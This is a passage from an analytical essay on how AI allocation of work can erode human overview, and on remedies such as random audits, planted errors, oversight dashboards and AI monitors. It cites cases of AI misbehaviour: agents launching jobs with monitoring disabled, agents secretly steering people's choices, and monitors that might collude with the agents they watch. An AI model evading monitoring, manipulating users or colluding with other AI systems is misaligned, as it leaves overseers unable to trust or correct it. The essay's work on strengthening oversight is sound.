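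His examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide slide unlikely. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and workers' rights, while China's government tightly controls both its economy and public debate. People may even respond to powerful AI before it exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of a technological breakthrough changes society enough to redirect the technology.

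Jedlička overstates the case a little when he says that Kulveit and colleagues consider only reinforcing feedback. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI and public resistance, but expect competition to weaken these and surveillance to suppress unrest. A fairer criticism is that they give little attention to how people organise and offer little argument for their pessimism about resistance. Jedlička's own examples don't settle whether resistance would work, because, as he acknowledges, the Luddites had little lasting effect. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that people could still lose control for good.

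His objection is strongest where the harm is obvious. A clerk who loses a job to an agent knows it, and so do the clerk's colleagues and union. But each applicant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses sees only their own case, and people can't organise against a pattern until somebody has connected the cases. Machine allocation could therefore weaken some of the resistance that Jedlička expects, because officials who would once have seen the pattern and leaked it to a journalist no longer see it. Applicants could still compare cases, as the subpostmasters did, because the allocator doesn't control what they tell one another.

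### Would slow institutions help?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than any limit on what it can do. They see institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform.

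Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a related argument, observing that AI has spread through safety-critical fields only decades after its invention. If that continues, hospitals and benefits offices will have time to discover what their staff no longer see, and they can learn from each other's mistakes.

But slow change helps only if people use the time to learn. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't depend on fast change, and a slow loss of overview may be harder to notice than a sudden one. Some changes in who checks AI's work also happen quickly. For example, Anthropic made automatic checks the default for new coding sessions on many of its plans.

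Human review is also one of the bottlenecks that slow AI down, and machine allocation can relieve it. An office that can't adopt agents because nobody has time to read their decisions can adopt them once a router cuts the reading to 5%. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every bottleneck. In medicine, for example, they ask whether drug testing could become faster, and criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed. They would presumably redesign human review rather than defend it as it is. Whether institutions remain a source of stability then depends on how well they redesign review, and competition may push them to judge the new arrangement only by its speed and accuracy.

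### From one team to a whole society

The direct evidence that machine allocation reduces awareness comes from small teams, above all the 20 people who spent a few minutes building Lego with a robot. Software developers who approve almost everything an agent asks for are evidence of weak oversight, but not of a society losing control. For gradual disempowerment to follow, the loss of awareness would have to last for years, and managers would have to fail to make up for it with audits and better reports. Many organisations would have to fail in similar ways at about the same time. Courts, journalists, competitors and voters would also have to miss the problem or be unable to correct it.

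A failure at one of these stages doesn't guarantee a failure at the next because, as Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A shop may not know why its agents reject certain receipts but still control whether it stays in business, for example by noticing that customers are leaving and switching AI suppliers. Societies have more such safeguards than teams do. But the stages aren't independent. If auditors, journalists and regulators all use similar models to decide what to read, one blind spot could defeat several safeguards.

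A society could also lose track of something important even if every team knew its own work perfectly. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) describes how specialisation can leave employees unaware that they are part of a violation when their individual acts are legitimate but together break the law. The same can happen between organisations. Forty companies might each depend on the same factory without knowing about the others, and nobody could detect this by running an experiment on a single team.

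Whether the loss would last depends mostly on how widespread it is. Suppose the shop switches off its agents. Its six remaining clerks can handle about 300 of the 2,000 daily claims at the old pace, so about 1,700 go unanswered on the first day. The shop can recover by hiring 34 people who have done similar work elsewhere. But if every shop, bank and benefits office had switched to agents years earlier, there would be few such people to hire. Training someone to judge refunds might take only weeks, but bank supervision or air traffic control takes much longer to learn. Even then, the loss would be permanent only if the people or systems in charge had no reason to rebuild, or if nobody else had the power to make them.

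Longer studies of real organisations could test some of these steps. Researchers could compare benefits offices that allocate work in different ways and record how long each systemic fault lasted, whether staff or claimants found it, and whether the office could still correct it. If faults lasted longer under machine allocation even where audits were good and the press was active, that would support the argument about societies much better than a Lego model can.

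## Can people keep the overview without losing the accuracy?

An organisation can probably keep much of the overview without making its decisions less accurate, but this takes staff time. In the most promising arrangement, the AI keeps allocating the work while people also read random cases. These checks take more effort as the AI becomes more capable relative to the people checking it, which makes it tempting to give the checking to another AI.

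No study found so far has measured people's overview with and without each remedy. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of some remedies and how well people use them. The rest of this comparison is inference.

| Remedy | What it can restore | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A fair sample of all the work | Staff time | Auditors may not recognise an error |
| Aggregate views, such as dashboards | Patterns across cases | Collecting the right data | They leave out whatever nobody recorded |
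| Rotation and unaided work | Familiarity with ordinary cases | Time, and sometimes accuracy | Each person sees only a few cases |
| A right to override the allocation | Involvement in who does what | Attention | People may use it to hand over more |
| Planted errors | Nothing directly, but they test whether reviewers still notice | Staff time and some goodwill | They cover only faults that somebody has imagined |

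Audits and unaided work give people cases the allocator would not have sent them, which weakens the first premise, that the allocator determines what people see. Aggregate views test the fourth premise, that summaries and dashboards don't fully replace what people lose.

### An audit of food benefits

The United States already runs a large random audit alongside more selective checks in its Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Every month, state administrators draw a random sample of recipient households. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate how much each state overpays and underpays. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits, so they have a strong reason to take the results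 seriously.

The auditors also record where in the case each error occurred and what caused it. An analyst can then count how often a state ignored housing costs that households had reported, a pattern a caseworker might never notice.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used these records to simulate checks that staff could make before paying benefits. Many states already use statistical models to select cases for review that are likely to contain errors. In the simulation, relying on such a model alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with an AI that flagged specific discrepancies. That result depends on assumptions about the AI, including that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file.

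Chohlas-Wood also assumes that the AI can't flag what applicants leave out, such as wages from a job they never mention. The state auditors have a chance of finding such omissions because they talk to people. An audit of refund claims should go beyond the agents' files for the same reason. The agents' case against the courier's receipts may convince an auditor who only rereads it, but a call to the courier will reveal the new layout.

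### What a random 5% would cost

Suppose the team in the photograph experiment had given a random 5% of the pictures to people working alone, whatever the AI's confidence. People alone were right 71.7% of the time, and the team was right 87.0% of the time when the AI delegated. If *r* is the share of pictures handed over, the new accuracy is

$$(1-r)\times 87.0\%+r\times 71.7\%$$

If *r* is 0.05, this comes to 86.2%, a loss of about 0.8 points. Machine allocation had added ten points to the AI's own accuracy, so the team would keep more than nine-tenths of that gain.

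An audit that runs alongside the AI reduces accuracy by less than that. A person classifies the picture without seeing the team's answer, which stands unless a closer look shows that it was wrong. This requires at most five extra classifications for every hundred pictures, plus the time spent on disagreements. If the person's answer automatically replaced the team's, accuracy would fall by the same 0.8 points.

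The refund department, which has six clerks and receives 2,000 claims a day, could hire a seventh clerk to start an audit. At the others' pace, this clerk could read about seventeen randomly chosen claims a day. The department would still need 33 fewer clerks than it did before it started using agents.

The figures from the photographs don't apply to a much stronger AI, because the classifier was only about five points more accurate than its human partners. Suppose a newer system is right 99.5% of the time and people are right 90% of the time. Giving people a random 5% of the cases would lower accuracy by only half a point, but it would nearly double the number of errors, from 5 to almost 10 per thousand cases. With the photographs, errors would rise only from 130 to 138 per thousand. If the work were so hard that people got only a tenth of it right, accuracy would fall by about 4.5 points.

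Auditing this stronger system would still not reduce accuracy, but it would produce many false alarms. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, and the auditor and the system make mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 104 of every thousand audited cases, and the auditor will be right in fewer than five of those. Somebody has to investigate all 104 to find the few that are the system's errors. Auditors who are repeatedly proved wrong may also stop trusting their own judgement and start agreeing with the AI.

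### Giving people work the machine could have done

In Google DeepMind's "Intelligent AI Delegation", Tomašev and colleagues accept a small loss of efficiency so that people keep practising work an AI could have done. When choosing tasks for junior staff, the system would track each person's progress. An AI agent could work with the employee, providing templates at first and withdrawing them as the employee improved.

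Junior staff often learn by repeating narrow tasks, and organisations are likely to give those tasks to agents first. Tomašev and colleagues worry that this would leave too few people with the experience to oversee agents later. They suggest requiring experts to give a detailed rationale with each judgement, or to explain how the decision might go wrong.

The proposal includes no experiment and no figure for how many tasks people should receive. Its stated aim is to preserve skill, but it would probably also preserve some overview, because clerks would see ordinary claims again. Even so, a router that picks claims for their difficulty might never send anyone the courier's receipts, because it would class them as obvious forgeries.

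The refund department could avoid much of this problem by first drawing claims at random from the whole stream, then using software to match them to clerks. New staff would get the straightforward claims and experienced staff the difficult ones. Together, the drawn claims would still be a fair sample, but no single clerk's share would be, so the clerks would have to compare their findings to benefit from the sample.

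Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI and rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They intend this to prevent fatigue and loss of skill, but rotation could also help people keep an overview. A clerk who spent last month answering complaints might recognise the courier's name in this month's random claims. The department would lose some speed whenever people changed jobs, though, and a clerk who moved too often might never become very good at any one job.

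Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own decision before they see the agent's. If the seven refund clerks took turns at the audit and worked this way, each would get a day of unaided practice every seven working days. This would both maintain their skill and give the department a fair sample, and a customer's refund would change only if they found a mistake. But the clerks might take less care if they knew the agents had already settled the claim.

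### A right to override the allocation

Some engineers have combined adaptive and adaptable automation, so that the machine allocates the work and a person can override it. Li, Sarter and colleagues tested such a hybrid on a simulated robotic arm in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (2013). The system set the level of automation, and operators could change it when they felt the need and had time.

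The researchers compared the hybrid with fixed, adaptive and adaptable arrangements. It improved performance and reduced workload in routine situations, and operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive versions. But Li and colleagues attribute these benefits mainly to excessive use of high levels of automation. A right to override may therefore do little to keep people involved, since they can use it to hand over more of the work.

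A refund clerk with this right could take any claim back from the agents, but would first need a reason to pick that claim out of 1,900. The right is more useful combined with a random audit. If the audit turned up two strange rejections, the clerk could order the agents to send every claim with that courier's receipts to staff until somebody found the cause.

Even people who are given a decision to make may not exercise much independent judgement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring. The figure alone doesn't show how much the agents changed people's minds, because some would have chosen the same option anyway.

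*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. An organisation that counted their checks, or asked how confident they felt, would have overrated their oversight.

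### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and work. They wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average share they wanted the AI to do was 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for professional work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

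People rated their trust in an AI agent alone at 3.02 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human-AI team. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent more or expected to save money. If organisations behave the same way, they will be least willing to pay for an audit when their agents seem most reliable.

Everyone who wanted at least some help from the AI also described how it should do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or make the final decision. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. In 3.3% of answers, people asked for sources, reasoning or proof that the agent had done the task, and a few may have asked for both review and evidence. Wheeler and colleagues didn't specifically ask about review in this question, so the true share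 who want it is probably higher.

The survey covered single tasks that people might hand over, not ongoing series of tasks. A person can approve every appointment and still not know that the agent has started favouring one clinic. The survey therefore gives some idea of how much people value the final say, but very little idea of how much they would value an overview.

### One person and several agents

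Interfaces that show what several agents are doing could help people keep track of them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most of them typically running three. The developers said they sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, or forgot which agent was working on which feature.

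Long and colleagues then built an interface with a planner that showed how tasks depended on one another, a log of what each agent had done, and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who each worked on two small apps of six tasks each, one with the interface and one without it. With the interface, the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and supervised an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest, up from 2.31. They also found the agents easier to keep track of and switched between them less.

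But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. They also didn't have to review the finished code, so the higher output doesn't account for the time checking would have taken. Tomašev and colleagues point out that organisations need to know how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The ParallelPilot experiment measured how many agents people could keep working, which may be larger.

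Organisations with thousands of agents would need a more condensed view. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes a dashboard that charts what agents are doing and how often people intervene, with a language model to answer questions about the data. A refund manager who suspected the courier could then ask for a count of refusals without waiting for an analyst. But the manager would be relying on another AI for the answer, and would still need a reason to ask about couriers.

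*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which examined how agents fail to do what their users expect, concludes that making agents' behaviour visible does not ensure effective oversight. It suggests that interfaces should show how an agent's actions relate to the user's request. In the refund department, an interface might show each group of refusals next to the rule the agents applied, which would help a manager understand a pattern as well as see it.

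### Planting errors to see who notices

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors. US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws in the work of their internal agents and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

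Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses an error could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. Clerks who expect punishment for missing a planted error may start to reject sound decisions to be safe.

Planting a few errors may also keep auditors alert and help them find real ones. In the experiment with cluttered pictures, people missed fewer tools when tools appeared more often. For the same reason, the test may overstate how well auditors perform when no errors are planted. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test.

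These tests usually plant one fault at a time, so they measure whether people can judge a single case. To test overview, an organisation would have to plant a pattern. The refund department could add 300 invented claims to a week's 10,000, all involving one fictitious courier and all wrongly refused. Auditors reading seventeen random claims a day would typically see two or three of the invented ones that week. The department would then check whether anyone connected them and asked about the courier. It would have to keep the invented claims out of its accounts and its agents' training data.

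Planted errors can also test an AI reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear how long a person would need to separate them from the real errors.

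### Could an AI keep the overview instead?

An AI monitor might make most of these remedies unnecessary. It could read all 2,000 refund claims every day and group them by courier, product or writing style without a person choosing the categories first. Reading seventeen random claims a day is a poor substitute. If the monitor reported every important pattern to the manager, it would hardly matter that no person had read the claims.

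AI companies already depend heavily on monitors. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that its agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people review about 50, which is at most one in a million transcripts.

A small share of the transcripts can be enough to reveal common faults if it is chosen at random. A random sample of 300 would very probably include an example of any fault that affected 1% of transcripts, whether there were a million or a hundred million in total. But people review 50 transcripts that the monitors flagged, which reveal little about what the monitors miss. A random sample would almost never include a single act of sabotage among millions of transcripts, so people still need monitors to look for sabotage.

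People would have to trust that a monitor covers all the work to rely on it for the overview. OpenAI says it monitors its leading models in most settings, not all, and Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched jobs with monitoring disabled. An organisation can check the monitor's coverage against records that neither the agents nor the monitor controls. The refund department could compare the claims in the monitor's report with the payments leaving its bank account.

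People would also have to trust that the monitor doesn't share the agents' blind spots. If it also mistakes the courier's receipts for forgeries, it will wrongly confirm that fraud has risen. Litvak's results support using several different systems, but also suggest that all of them may miss the same omissions. Staff could test for shared blind spots by planting faults, including patterns of faults, and by comparing the monitor's reports with their own investigations of random cases.

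The monitor would have to examine the agents together as well as one by one. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A monitor that judged each agent separately could miss a fault in what the team did, just as someone checking the forty purchases individually would have missed the dependence on one factory.

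The monitor must also report honestly and judge correctly what people need to know. Pistillo and colleagues think monitors might collude with the agents they watch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions, and people could check a monitor's reports in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues also mention "guardian agents", which would watch how people and agents work together and warn when oversight was getting worse. Guardian agents would need checking too. Other AI systems could do some of that checking, but unless people sometimes look at cases that no AI has chosen, every check will depend on another AI's judgement.

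Outsiders could do part of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access to data and systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could draw their own samples instead of relying on those that a monitor or the company selects.

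Finally, somebody has to act on the monitor's warnings. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency. Organisations can measure these delays and rehearse for a sudden increase in flags.

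A monitor that did well on all these checks would greatly weaken the fourth premise, because people would have good evidence that its summaries included what they needed to know. They would have to repeat the checks whenever the agents, the monitor or the work changed. Both the checks and legal duties of human oversight require staff who know the work well enough to recognise a misleading report. So the refund department would still need its seventh clerk, who could spend part of each day checking the monitor's reports against randomly chosen claims.
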